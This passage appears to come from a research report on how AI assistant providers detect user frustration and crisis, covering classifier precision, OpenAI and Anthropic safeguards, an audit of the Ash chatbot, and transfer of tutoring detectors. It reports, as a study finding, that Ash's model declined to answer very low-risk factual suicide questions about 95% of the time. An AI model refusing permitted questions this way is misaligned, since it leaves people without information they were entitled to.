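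These results complicate the weights in *TRACE*, because a correction is strong evidence that a reply failed, but the user often gets what they need later in the same conversation. A team that wants to find needs that remained unmet should therefore look at what happened after the correction, especially for users who kept rewording their requests without progress.

Productive friction was especially common in demanding work such as debugging software and developing a brand identity. Topics with high rates of both friction and productive friction made up 33.0% of all topics but 40.8% of the consequential or high-stakes tasks. An assistant that avoided all friction might ask fewer useful questions in these tasks.

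The screen identifies events that may or may not frustrate the user. Only 0.9% of all users were rude to Claude. Even if every rude user had encountered friction, they would account for less than 2% of the conversations that passed the screen. Users in the other conversations could have been frustrated without being rude. Most users (81.5%) wrote bluntly, which might reflect annoyance or just the way people type to a chatbot.

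Friction doesn't always show a need that the provider should meet. The study counts users who pressure Claude to get past a refusal as actively recovering, although some of those refusals may have been right.

The accuracy of the 49.7% figure is also unknown. For each question, the researchers compared the model's answers with their own on ten public ChatGPT conversations. The model was right 56% of the time at first, and they revised the prompts until it was right every time on those same ten conversations. They couldn't check its answers on the Claude conversations because privacy rules prevented them from reading the transcripts.

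### When users are content with a poor answer

A user can be satisfied with an answer that serves them badly. One example is what Potts and Sudhof call the "confidence trap", in which the assistant states something false with unwarranted certainty and the user believes it. The user may then thank the assistant and ask interested follow-up questions, both of which SPUR counts as signs of satisfaction. Ratings don't solve this problem, since Sharma and colleagues found that conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or actions received more thumbs-up than average.

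When the user doesn't complain, finding an unmet need requires checking the assistant's answer, because even a better model of the user's reaction would have no complaint to detect. Checking the answer is harder than spotting a complaint. In Potts and Sudhof's data, two models' labels agreed fairly well on whether the user had corrected the assistant (kappa 0.70), less on whether the assistant had made a factual error (0.49), and very little on whether it had made an assumption without telling the user (0.20).

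Users with low expectations are also easy to miss, because they may see that an answer is poor but not complain if they didn't expect a better one. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* shows how much ratings depend on the person. A method that reused a user's earlier ratings had a correlation of 0.33 with their new ones, compared with 0.21 for the best generic LLM judge.

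Personalised estimates can make this blind spot worse. The benchmark's main evaluator adjusts its scores to match the distribution of each user's past ratings, and counts 4 or 5 out of 5 as satisfied. If a user has given only 4s and 5s, her adjusted score cannot fall below 4. The adjustment may predict her next rating well, but it prevents the evaluator from flagging her as dissatisfied, however poor the answer is.

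### Evidence from outside the log

The provider can use a follow-up survey to ask users whether they got what they needed. To learn about users who don't complain, it should invite a random sample that includes people who left after one chatbot reply. Asking a day or a week later gives them time to try the advice and discover mistakes. But people who answer the survey may differ from those who don't, and some users will never learn that the chatbot's advice was wrong.

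Return visits can be measured for every user, including those who ignore surveys, but they are weak evidence about any one conversation. In *Reading Between the Lines*, developers whose messages were more positive during the first four weeks were slightly more likely to use the assistant in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in who returned. Someone may stay away because their project is finished, or return because the last answer failed, so a return is more informative when the user asks the same question again.

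Task outcomes can reveal failures that the user never noticed. A company can check whether code passed its tests, whether a refund arrived or whether a customer had to phone about the same problem. These records don't depend on the user's mood or expectations, but they exist only for some tasks, and an outcome can have causes outside the conversation. If the man with the parking fine never filed an appeal, the assistant may have told him he had no case, or it may have given him the wrong city's procedure and he decided it wasn't worth asking again. Asking him in a survey could show which happened.

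## How do deployed chatbots look for distress, and how often are they right?

Providers try to recognise distress during the conversation, because a follow-up survey would come too late for a user in crisis. They train the chatbot to detect warning signs, and some also run a separate classifier that flags possible distress in the messages. Companies have published much more about how well their chatbots reply than about how many people in crisis their classifiers miss. Because crises are rare, even an accurate detector can raise more false flags than true ones.

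### What OpenAI and Anthropic run

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes three guides, or "taxonomies", each for recognizing one kind of sensitive conversation and deciding how ChatGPT should and shouldn't reply. One covers psychosis, mania and milder signs such as isolated delusions. Another covers suicide and self-harm. The third covers emotional reliance, in which users seem attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, obligations or well-being.

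A single message may not be enough to tell whether a guide applies. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The user could be joking or could have stopped seeing friends.

Users in distress can also sound cheerful. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a hypothetical user who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically claims to be invincible and able to drive around the clock. OpenAI concedes that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could reinforce the belief by responding with curiosity.

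OpenAI also runs classifiers that block replies which go against ChatGPT's safety training. It admitted in August 2025 that some content had got through, usually because "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", and said it was adjusting the thresholds. These failures to block content don't show how often OpenAI fails to notice a user at risk. The company also said its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

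Anthropic runs a suicide and self-harm classifier on Claude.ai. This small AI model scans active conversations for moments when the user might benefit from more support, and a flag brings up a banner with helplines. It flags possible suicidal thoughts and also fictional scenarios that centre on suicide or self-harm, so a novelist writing such a scene could see the banner. That would be a false alarm only if the classifier were meant just to find people in danger, which is a narrower purpose than the one Anthropic gave it.

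A classifier that flags all fiction about suicide would catch users whose stories are about their own suicide, though it would also flag novelists. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran more than 50,000 conversations between simulated users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models dating from May 2024 to July 2026. The newer models responded much better than older ones to users in obvious crisis, but they still helped with creative writing when details suggested that it was about the user's own suicide. "Models aren't great at detecting that", Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Fried and Mills (2026), in *AI safety gaps*. A model might also detect the signs and help anyway, and the reply alone may not show which happened.

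Anthropic gives no recall or precision for its classifier. Its published figures describe Claude's replies in tests about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk and in 86% of longer test conversations. Anthropic chose or wrote these test cases to be about the topic, so the results can't show how many people at risk the classifier would find among millions of ordinary conversations.

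### The emotion classifiers in the OpenAI and MIT study

OpenAI has described the classifiers it built for research more fully. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used 25 of them to look for emotional cues in conversations. Each classifier is a prompt that asks a language model one question, such as whether the assistant used a pet name for the user, and the model answers "yes", "no" or "unsure".

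The classifiers work in two stages. Five check the whole conversation for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 check for specific cues, such as a user seeking support, and run only if a related theme is detected. This saves a lot of computing, because most conversations contain little emotion. But if the broad classifiers miss a lonely user, the specific ones never run. If the broad stage catches 80% of the relevant conversations and the specific stage catches 90% of those, together they find only 72%.

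One version marks the whole conversation if the classifier flags a single message. Phang and colleagues note that this produces more false positives in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 5% of five-message conversations but 39% of fifty-message ones (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The researchers ran a separate analysis to adjust for this, and for conversations on the live platform they asked the model about each conversation as a whole.

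The live analysis covered more than 3 million conversations, all in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, and no person read them. The researchers focused on about 6,000 heavy users. Most of these users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered them in over half of their conversations.

Phang and colleagues surveyed users to see whether the classifiers matched what people said about themselves. They received 4,076 replies but could compare only about 400 users' answers with classifier results, partly because they needed people who mostly used English with ChatGPT. Users who said they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, as well as the classifiers for affection and seeking support. This is partly unsurprising, since people who consider a chatbot a friend are likely to talk to it affectionately.

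A four-week trial run with the MIT Media Lab provides a better check on the classifiers. Its 981 participants first answered a standard loneliness questionnaire, and those who were lonelier later showed more emotional cues in their conversations. This is evidence that the classifiers detect real differences between groups of people. It doesn't show that they can identify a lonely individual or detect a crisis, since neither loneliness nor affection for a chatbot amounts to one.

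The researchers tested each classifier on only a small set of internal examples, and they present the results as descriptive statistics, not as "a high-precision description of individual interactions". *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a summary by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, also cautions that the classifiers may miss important nuances and that the research covered only English conversations.

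### How many users show signs of a crisis?

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for each of its three taxonomies.

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implied thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

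A user who shows several signs is counted in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up to say that 0.37% of users show at least one sign. The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the figure for messages includes implied ones. The 0.15% of users could therefore leave out people who express despair only indirectly.

OpenAI calls the figures its best current estimates and warns that they "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change. It adds that small differences in measurement can greatly change numbers this low.

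A weekly share also can't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and 7.8% (52 × 0.15%) if different users did so each week. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between.

Bentley and colleagues state that OpenAI reported roughly 1.2 million weekly users who indicate a suicide plan or intent, which is 0.15% of 800 million. They omit OpenAI's qualification that these were only potential signs. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026 but gave no new rates for distress. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported more than one billion in September. At the 2025 rate, a billion users would include 1.5 million people showing these signs, but this estimate assumes that the rate was accurate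 and hasn't changed.

Transluce's evaluation provides newer information about real conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned a week of their users' chats and shared anonymised patterns, but not the conversations. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users more realistic, and released a dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health.

### Why most flags can be wrong

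Suppose a detector checks 1,000,000 users in a week and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are at risk of suicide. With a recall of 95%, it flags 1,425 of them and misses 75. With a specificity of 99%, it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only 1,425 of its 11,410 flags are correct, so its precision is 12.5%.

For base rate *b*, recall *r* and specificity *s*:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*))

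Higher specificity makes a huge difference:

| Specificity | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12.5% |
| 99.9% | 1,425 | 999 | 58.8% |
| 99.99% | 1,425 | 100 | 93.5% |

Higher recall would barely change the precision. If the detector with 99% specificity caught all 1,500 people at risk, its precision would rise only from 12.5% to 13.1%. At 95% recall, specificity has to reach about 99.86% for half of the flags to be right. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

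With a billion users, a detector with 99% specificity would raise about 10 million false flags a week, too many for any provider to have people read them all carefully. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with disturbing ChatGPT messages.

A slower, more thorough model can improve precision by checking every flag. Suppose this model keeps 95% of the true flags and rejects 90% of the false ones. The 11,410 flags fall to about 2,350, of which 1,354 are right, and precision rises to 58%. But the check discards the flags for 71 people who were at risk, so overall recall falls from 95% to 90%. It also doesn't help when both models misclassify a joking "I'm dead" as a warning sign.

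Precision also varies with who uses the product. The same detector, with 95% recall and 99% specificity, would have 49% precision on a mental-health service where 1% of conversations involved risk. Precision might even vary within one product. In an early sample of 398,707 ChatGPT conversations, Phang and colleagues found that voice conversations triggered most of their emotion classifiers 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations did. If emotional cues really were that much more common in voice conversations, a flag there would be more likely to be right.

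### Correcting an estimate for the detector's errors

An analyst who only wants to know how common a state is can correct for these errors with the formula used earlier for frustration, (*f* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1), where *f* is the share of users flagged. The detector with 99% specificity flags 11,410 of a million users, or 1.141%. The formula gives (0.01141 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.15%, which is the true rate.

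The analyst must know the specificity almost exactly to get this answer. The table shows how the estimate changes if the detector still flags 1.141% of users but the analyst assumes slightly different error rates.

| Assumed specificity | Assumed recall | Estimated share at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 95% | 0.15% |
| 99.1% | 95% | 0.26% |
| 98.9% | 95% | 0.04% |
| 98.8% | 95% | −0.06% |
| 99.0% | 75% | 0.19% |

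An error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity moves the estimate from 0.15% to 0.04% or 0.26%, because 0.1% of a million users is 1,000 people, which is large compared with the 1,500 who are actually at risk. An error of 0.2 points can make the estimate negative. Recall matters much less, since a 20-point error changes the estimate only to 0.19%.

To measure specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, a team would have to label about 38,000 randomly chosen users who were not at risk. Even then, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.26%. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 points would take a hundred times as many labels.

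OpenAI's October post doesn't give its detector's recall or specificity, or say whether the estimates allow for errors. Suppose 0.15% was the uncorrected share of users flagged. If the detector had 95% recall and 99.9% specificity, the true share would be about 0.05%, because two-thirds of the flags would be mistakes. If it had 50% recall and 99.99% specificity, the true share would be about 0.28%. Both detectors are plausible, so the true figure could be a third of the published one or nearly twice as high.

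A better method, as with frustration, is to label samples of both flagged and unflagged users. In the example, checking 1,000 of the 11,410 flags would show that about 12.5% were right, give or take two percentage points. Correctly flagged users would then be 0.14% of all users, give or take about 0.02 points, a much narrower range than the formula gives. Missed cases are harder to estimate because only 75 of the 988,590 unflagged users are at risk, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain one or none. Labelling also requires someone to read private conversations, which Phang and colleagues designed their study to avoid.

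### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

The most detailed public check of a deployed system comes from Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) looked for suicidal thoughts and for self-injury without suicidal intent in 20,000 randomly chosen conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research.

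Ash has two safety layers. The conversational model is trained to recognise risk and refer the user to a crisis line, such as the US hotline 988. A separate classifier reads only the user's messages. It uses a fast model to catch as many risky messages as possible, then a slower language model to remove false flags. A confirmed flag displays a banner with crisis resources, whatever the chatbot says.

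The auditors used another language model as a judge and ran it four times on each conversation. When the judge flagged a conversation that the live classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Positive judge runs needed, out of four | 1 | 3 | – |
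| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Live classifier had also flagged | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Psychologists reviewed | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Psychologists confirmed risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Chatbot had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |

The live classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, and the chatbot itself gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-injury. In one, the user made an ambiguous reference to "SH" at the end of the session. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact someone but didn't mention a hotline. In the third, it calmed the user without offering resources, and the user later wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away.

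Two layers of detection can be better than one, as one user's case shows. The user had explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colours showed how urgent they were. Later the user wrote only in the code. The classifier didn't flag those messages because they didn't mention self-harm or suicide explicitly, but the chatbot recognised the code and gave crisis resources.

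Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. But the 800 conversations include 264 in which psychologists found no risk, and 456 that they didn't review because the classifier had already flagged them. Among the 80 confirmed cases of risk that the classifier missed, the chatbot failed to give resources in 3, or 3.75%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 11%.

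The judge also limits what this part of the audit can find, because it and the chatbot are both language models and may miss the same things. If a user hinted at suicide in a way that neither detected, the conversation would never have reached a psychologist.

### What six cases can show

To look for such blind spots, psychologists read another 600 conversations chosen at random from the 20,000, without knowing the judge's or the classifier's results. They found risk in 6. The chatbot had given crisis resources in all 6. The judge had flagged all 6, plus 5 conversations that involved no risk, so in this sample its recall was 100%, its specificity 99.2% and its precision 54.5% (6 of 11).

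These are the audit judge's figures, not the live classifier's. They also depend on risk being fairly common among Ash's users. If only 0.15% of conversations involved risk, a judge with the same recall and specificity would have a precision of about 15%.

Catching 6 out of 6 is weak evidence of perfect recall. A judge that caught 80% of cases would still catch six in a row about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 54.1% to 100%. The lower end is the recall at which a judge would catch six in a row only 2.5% of the time. Precision is also uncertain, with an interval of roughly 23% to 83%.

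Stamatis and colleagues also estimated how often the whole system might fail to give resources to someone at risk. They found no such failure in the 600 conversations, which puts the upper 95% limit on the failure rate at about 0.5%. At that rate, a sample of 600 would contain no failures about 5% of the time, because 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, approximates this limit as 3/*n* after *n* cases without a failure, which here is 3/600.

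The 0.5% limit is a share of all conversations, and only 1% of those in the sample involved risk. Most of the 600 users needed no crisis resources, so their conversations are weak evidence of how the system treats users who do. The system succeeded with all 6 users at risk, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. The 77 successes out of 80 are better evidence for this group, although they include only cases that the judge could recognise.

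The audit doesn't report what share of the conversations involving risk the live classifier caught, but the random sample makes it possible to estimate an upper limit. Psychologists found risk in 1% of the sample, which would mean about 200 cases in the 20,000 conversations. The classifier missed at least 80 cases, so on its own it would have caught at most 60%. The sample contained so few cases that the true rate of risk could be as high as about 2.2%, in which case the classifier could have caught up to 82%. If psychologists had confirmed all 456 conversations that the judge and classifier both flagged, the classifier would have caught 456 of 536 cases, or 85%. But at least 2.7% of all conversations would then have involved risk, which is above the 2.2% upper estimate from the sample.

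The chatbot made up for most of these misses, but the audit doesn't report how often it gave crisis resources to people who didn't need them, so a chatbot that recommended a hotline to everyone would never fail by the audit's measure. In a separate test, Stamatis and colleagues asked several models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated four of the questions as very low risk, such as how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. Without its other safety features, Ash's model answered these four directly only about 5% of the time, while three GPT-5 models always did. The researchers acknowledge that Ash's low rate could reflect caution suited to the risk or indiscriminate avoidance.

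In September, the auditors sent a conversation to the psychologists if at least one of four runs flagged it, and the false flags created more work than the psychologists could sustain. The auditors therefore raised the threshold to three runs for December. They had some evidence that this was safe, because all three failures in September were in conversations flagged at least three times. But although none of the 318 conversations flagged once or twice contained a failure, the true failure rate for such conversations could still be as high as about 0.9%, by the rule of three.

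Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI. The counts may still be right, and the paper reports the three failures in detail, but outsiders can't check how the psychologists labelled the conversations because the transcripts are private. The users also volunteered their data, and they may differ from users who didn't in how distressed they are or how openly they write. The study covered only suicide and self-injury, so it didn't measure how well Ash recognises psychosis, mania or eating disorders.

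### Testing a system from outside

Outsiders can test a deployed chatbot without the company's data by posing as users in distress. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes such a test from October 2026. The institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, ran the same prompts before and after OpenAI launched its teen version of ChatGPT in August. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers considered warranted.

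The testers also explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, but no parent alert arrived. They received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. In total, 450 prompts triggered two parent alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

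Two alerts from 450 prompts can't be read as a recall of 0.4%, because many prompts came from the same accounts and some may not have warranted an alert. OpenAI also disputes the test. It told Reuters, as relayed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), that linking accounts and activating alerts can take several hours, so most of the tests may have ended before the feature was on. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked long enough and that none received a timely alert.

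The dispute is hard to settle from outside because testers see only whether an alert arrives. When none does, ChatGPT might have failed to recognise the risk, recognised it and waited for more evidence, or had no active parent account to notify. OpenAI's records could distinguish these cases. When the teen version launched, Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* reported that the public didn't know how often the system fails to send an alert when it should.

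## How much of the tutoring method carries over to AI assistants?

Most of the procedure for building and testing tutoring detectors carries over to AI assistants, but the trained detectors probably don't. An algebra detector uses wrong answers, hint requests and pauses between steps, and an assistant's log has no direct equivalent for most of these. No published study appears to have trained a detector on tutoring logs and tested it on conversations with a general-purpose assistant. The evidence comes from comparing tutoring software with assistants, and from studies that applied detectors trained on one tutor or group of students to another.

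| Part of the tutoring method | With an assistant | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on people left out of the training data | Carries over intact | Accounts can take the place of student records |
| Matching each label to the log by time | Carries over intact | Messages have timestamps |
| Features for repetition, help-seeking and pauses | Needs rebuilding | Users choose their own tasks, so their steps aren't comparable |
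| A short list of academic emotions | Needs rebuilding | People also bring grief, fear and loneliness |
| A session with fixed limits | Needs rebuilding | The user decides when a conversation starts and ends |
| A known population | Needs rebuilding | Providers often don't know a user's age or background |
| A right answer for every task | No counterpart for most tasks | Few requests have an answer key |
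| An observer in the room | No counterpart outside a laboratory | People use assistants in private |

### Tasks, steps and sessions

A tutor sets problems and marks the student's answers, whereas a user sets problems for an AI assistant and judges its answers. A count of the student's errors would therefore become a count of the assistant's errors, but the log rarely shows whether an answer was wrong. Programming is a partial exception, because the software can record whether the code passed its tests.

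Gaming the system also loses most of its meaning when the user isn't supposed to be learning. A student who clicks through to the last hint skips the work her teacher wanted her to do, but an accountant who asks for a finished spreadsheet formula without wanting to learn how it works is using the assistant as intended.

Every student who reaches the equation 3*x* + 7 = 25 faces the same step, so a developer can tell whether 40 seconds is slow by comparing students. But a user who waits 40 seconds before replying to an assistant may be reading a long answer, running code or away from the keyboard. Even within tutoring, lessons can have such different interfaces that equivalent behaviour looks quite different in their logs, as Baker, Corbett and colleagues point out in *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*.

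Rules written by experts may carry over to a new system better than learned ones. In *Cross-System Transfer of Machine Learned and Knowledge Engineered Models*, Paquette, Baker and colleagues (2015) compared two detectors of students gaming the system, using tutoring material that neither was built for. The expert-written detector, which looks for 13 patterns of actions, outperformed the partly machine-learned one. Expert rules describe the behaviour itself, so they may depend less on the details of one interface than a learned detector does.

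Assistant developers might find the definitions behind tutoring detectors more useful than the trained models. For example, "asks again for something the last reply failed to provide" describes a stuck user of either a tutor or an assistant, and a language model could look for it in a conversation.

Session limits help a developer interpret silence and departure. In the studies that Morais and colleagues reviewed, sessions usually lasted between 30 minutes and two hours, mostly at school. It is therefore unusual for a student to stop after one minute, but an assistant's user who leaves that soon may have finished. Classroom observers can also explain a gap in the log. For example, they usually count a student as on task if the student has a raised hand and is waiting for the teacher.

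### What the classroom labels leave out

BROMP's developers chose emotions that are fairly common in classrooms, related to learning and possible to infer from a log. Their manual also defines anger, sadness and dejection (sadness over failure), but most coding schemes omit them. People can bring any of these feelings to an assistant, often because of something outside the conversation.

Zambrano and colleagues explain that observers are trained to skip a student who is clearly upset because of a social interaction rather than the software. This makes sense for researchers who want to improve a mathematics program, since its designers can't fix a quarrel between students. But a user may want to talk to an AI assistant about such a quarrel.

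The detailed advice from Ocumpaugh and colleagues is less strict, so the labels do include some of these feelings, but in a misleading way. If a student has stopped working and is frustrated with her neighbour, the observer should code frustration, because the neighbour has become her main activity. If she is annoyed with the neighbour but still working, engaged concentration is probably the better code. If she is sobbing as she works, the observer will probably code a question mark, which leaves her out of the data.

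Suppose that observers watch 1,000 moments and skip the 5 in which a student is upset about something at home. The detector's test then covers only the other 995. The detector might find 60% of the moments of frustration, but its recall for distress would be undefined because the test includes no examples of distress. It might flag a despairing student because she has stopped working, or miss her because she is working steadily, and we couldn't tell which from its accuracy on frustration.

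The manual's definition of frustration includes the word "distress", but there it means being visibly upset, usually about the task, rather than being in a personal crisis.

### Do detectors work for new groups of people?

A detector that works for some students can fail for others, even in the same country and on the same software. In 2014, Ocumpaugh and other researchers tested emotion detectors for ASSISTments, a mathematics program, with urban, suburban and rural students. According to Morais and colleagues' summary, the detectors were usable with a population only if the training data had included it.

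A larger study had more encouraging results. Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) grouped 69,174 users of Algebra Nation by demographics and how they typically used the platform. Detectors trained on one group did about as well on the others, although separate detectors for each group did slightly better. D'Mello and Jensen report that detectors trained on the platform's algebra students also carried over to 28,458 geometry students.

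Several differences could explain why the two studies' results differ. The Algebra Nation detectors used 22 general actions, such as pausing a video, which may mean much the same in any lesson. They were also trained on students' own reports and on data from far more students. But their predictions were weak to begin with, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

Data from earlier groups may still reduce the work of building a detector for a new one. In a 2021 simulation using observers' labels from middle-school mathematics classes, Karumbaiah and Lan tested algorithms that choose which students observers should label next. Starting the algorithms with data from earlier classes helped some of them, depending on whether the new school was urban or suburban.

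These studies all took place in the United States, as did 16 of the 19 in the review by Morais and colleagues. Only seven of the 19 discussed whether their detectors would work for other kinds of learners.

BROMP's developers have found that even the labels need to change between countries. Local researchers in India told them that expressing frustration was inappropriate, so observers there code contempt instead. Observers in the Philippines have more difficulty coding confusion, possibly because showing it is less acceptable. Certification in one country doesn't count in another, and when Ocumpaugh and colleagues wrote the manual, only three people had qualified in a country other than their own.

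Written complaints probably vary too. A detector trained on blunt messages might miss a user brought up to hint politely at problems. A language model trained on text in many languages may handle this variation better than a tutoring detector, but developers would have to test this. In Saito and colleagues' study, the user's previous message helped anomaly detection in English but didn't give the same advantage in Polish, Spanish or Japanese.

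A single accuracy figure can hide such failures. Suppose that 900 English speakers and 100 Japanese speakers use an assistant, and 20% of each group are frustrated. A detector catches 126 of the 180 frustrated English speakers (70%) but only 6 of the 20 frustrated Japanese speakers (30%). Its overall recall is 66%, almost as high as its recall for English speakers.

Testing every group separately requires many labels. Twenty languages and four age bands make 80 groups. If 20% of users are frustrated, a provider would have to label 40,000 randomly sampled users to find 100 frustrated ones in each group. OpenAI reported explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of users, and for a state that rare, the provider would have to label about 5.3 million.

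### LLM tutors as a halfway case

Tutors built on large language models (LLMs) let students write whatever they like, as AI assistants do, but they usually still have a subject to teach and problems with known answers, like older tutors.

*The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) argues that LLM tutors should keep the older detectors of gaming the system, wheel-spinning and emotion. The main reason it gives is that the detectors were trained on classroom observations that weren't available for training language models. It suggests adding a detector's output to the language model's prompt so the tutor can adapt its reply when a student seems frustrated.

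One of their examples depends on a record of right and wrong answers, which assistants rarely have. After a student gives a wrong answer, the tutor uses her earlier answers to estimate whether she has mastered the skill and merely slipped. If she has probably slipped, the tutor encourages her to check her work. If she probably hasn't mastered the skill, it may ask her to explain her reasoning.

Vanacore and colleagues make an argument but don't test it, and one of them, Ryan Baker, co-developed BROMP and many of the detectors. Most of those detectors were trained on clicks and short answers, so they would need new features to work on conversations. The PyTutor study by Zhang and colleagues examined emotion in conversations with an LLM tutor, but its labels came only from language models, so it can't show whether the older detectors would work there.

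Meng and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors*, used the older definitions to create simulated students for testing AI tutors. They first applied fixed rules to real logs:

- **Gaming:** a wrong answer in under 2 seconds, a request for the final hint on the first attempt, or at least three hints within five consecutive steps with response times under 30 seconds.
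- **Wheel-spinning:** more than ten attempts at one skill without three correct answers in a row, or more than eight attempts with under 35% correct.
- **Off task:** activity that resumes after a gap of between 5 and 30 minutes.

They called a session engaged if it contained no gaming or wheel-spinning and less than 10% off-task behaviour. Sessions with overlapping or unclear patterns counted as mixed. The rules gave very different results on different datasets:

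| Dataset | Sessions | Gaming | Wheel-spinning | Off task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments, 2009 | 6,866 | 7.4% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| ASSISTments, 2012 | 24,270 | 3.9% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Eedi | 19,868 | 31.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| EdNet-KT1 | 11,208 | – | – | 3.4% |

Students on Eedi, another learning platform, may really have gamed the system four times as often as the 2009 ASSISTments students, or the two programs may have recorded similar behaviour differently. The rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

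Two people also sorted 100 ASSISTments sessions into the five states, with a kappa of 0.78. They worked from summaries of the logs and never saw the students, so their agreement shows that people can apply the definitions consistently, but not that the definitions capture what students were doing. Of the sessions on which the two agreed, the rules had labelled 21 as gaming, but the two classed only 9 of these as gaming and 7 as wheel-spinning. A student who guesses to avoid work and one who keeps trying and failing can leave similar records.

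The simulated students whose states were easiest to distinguish had less realistic response times. When GPT-4o received only a description of the state to imitate, a classifier identified that state 76.2% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A smaller model trained on real sessions matched students' response times more closely, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 30.4%. Meng and Lin caution that the two simulators used different underlying models, so the training may not explain the whole difference. Still, a detector tested only on simulated users could appear much more accurate than it would be with real ones.

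The tutoring rules would misclassify some users of an AI assistant. If each follow-up question counted as a hint request, a curious user who quickly asked three could be labeled as gaming the system. A cook who came back after 20 minutes to ask about the oven temperature would count as off task.

### Would a tutoring detector work on an assistant?

The best reason to expect some of the method to carry over is that people who are stuck often behave in similar ways. They try again, ask for help and eventually stop. Repetition and lack of progress seemed to help language models find frustration in the booking calls, much as runs of errors and hint requests help tutoring detectors. Some of these detectors have also kept working when the tutor or subject changed.

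Another good practice in tutoring research is testing detectors on students left out of the training data. Researchers did this in 16 of the 19 studies that Morais and colleagues reviewed. Researchers studying assistants have not always taken the same precaution.

The main argument against transfer is that the same action means different things in different tasks. For example, repeated attempts at an equation usually mean that the student is failing, but people often make repeated requests to an assistant when nothing has gone wrong. Tutoring detectors were only modestly accurate even in their own programs, and the ASSISTments detectors worked less well when only the student population changed. Applying the method to an assistant would change the task, the log and the population together, and often the source of the labels too.

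Language models can interpret a message such as "this is the third time I've asked", which a tutoring detector might reduce to a count of repeated requests. The tutoring detector would therefore be useful only if timing and repetition revealed frustration or distress that a language model missed, perhaps in users who write very little. For now, developers have good reason to adopt the testing procedure and try the behavioural definitions, but little reason to expect a trained tutoring detector to work unchanged.

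### An experiment that would test transfer

Researchers could train a frustration detector on logs from a scripted dialogue tutor such as AutoTutor, then test it unchanged on assistant conversations. They would need the same kind of label for both, because if observers labelled the students and assistant users labelled themselves, a poor result could come from the detector or from the difference in labelling. Self-reports are the practical choice. Volunteers in both settings would answer the same question about frustration at random moments.

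The detector should use only features that exist in both tutoring and chatbot logs. These could include how closely a message resembles the previous one, whether messages are getting shorter, and how long the person pauses compared with their usual pause. A tutoring system that records only clicks would be a poor starting point because its logs contain no messages to compare.

The researchers would then test several detectors on the same assistant users, none of whom had contributed training data:

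| Detector | What the result would show |
|---|---|
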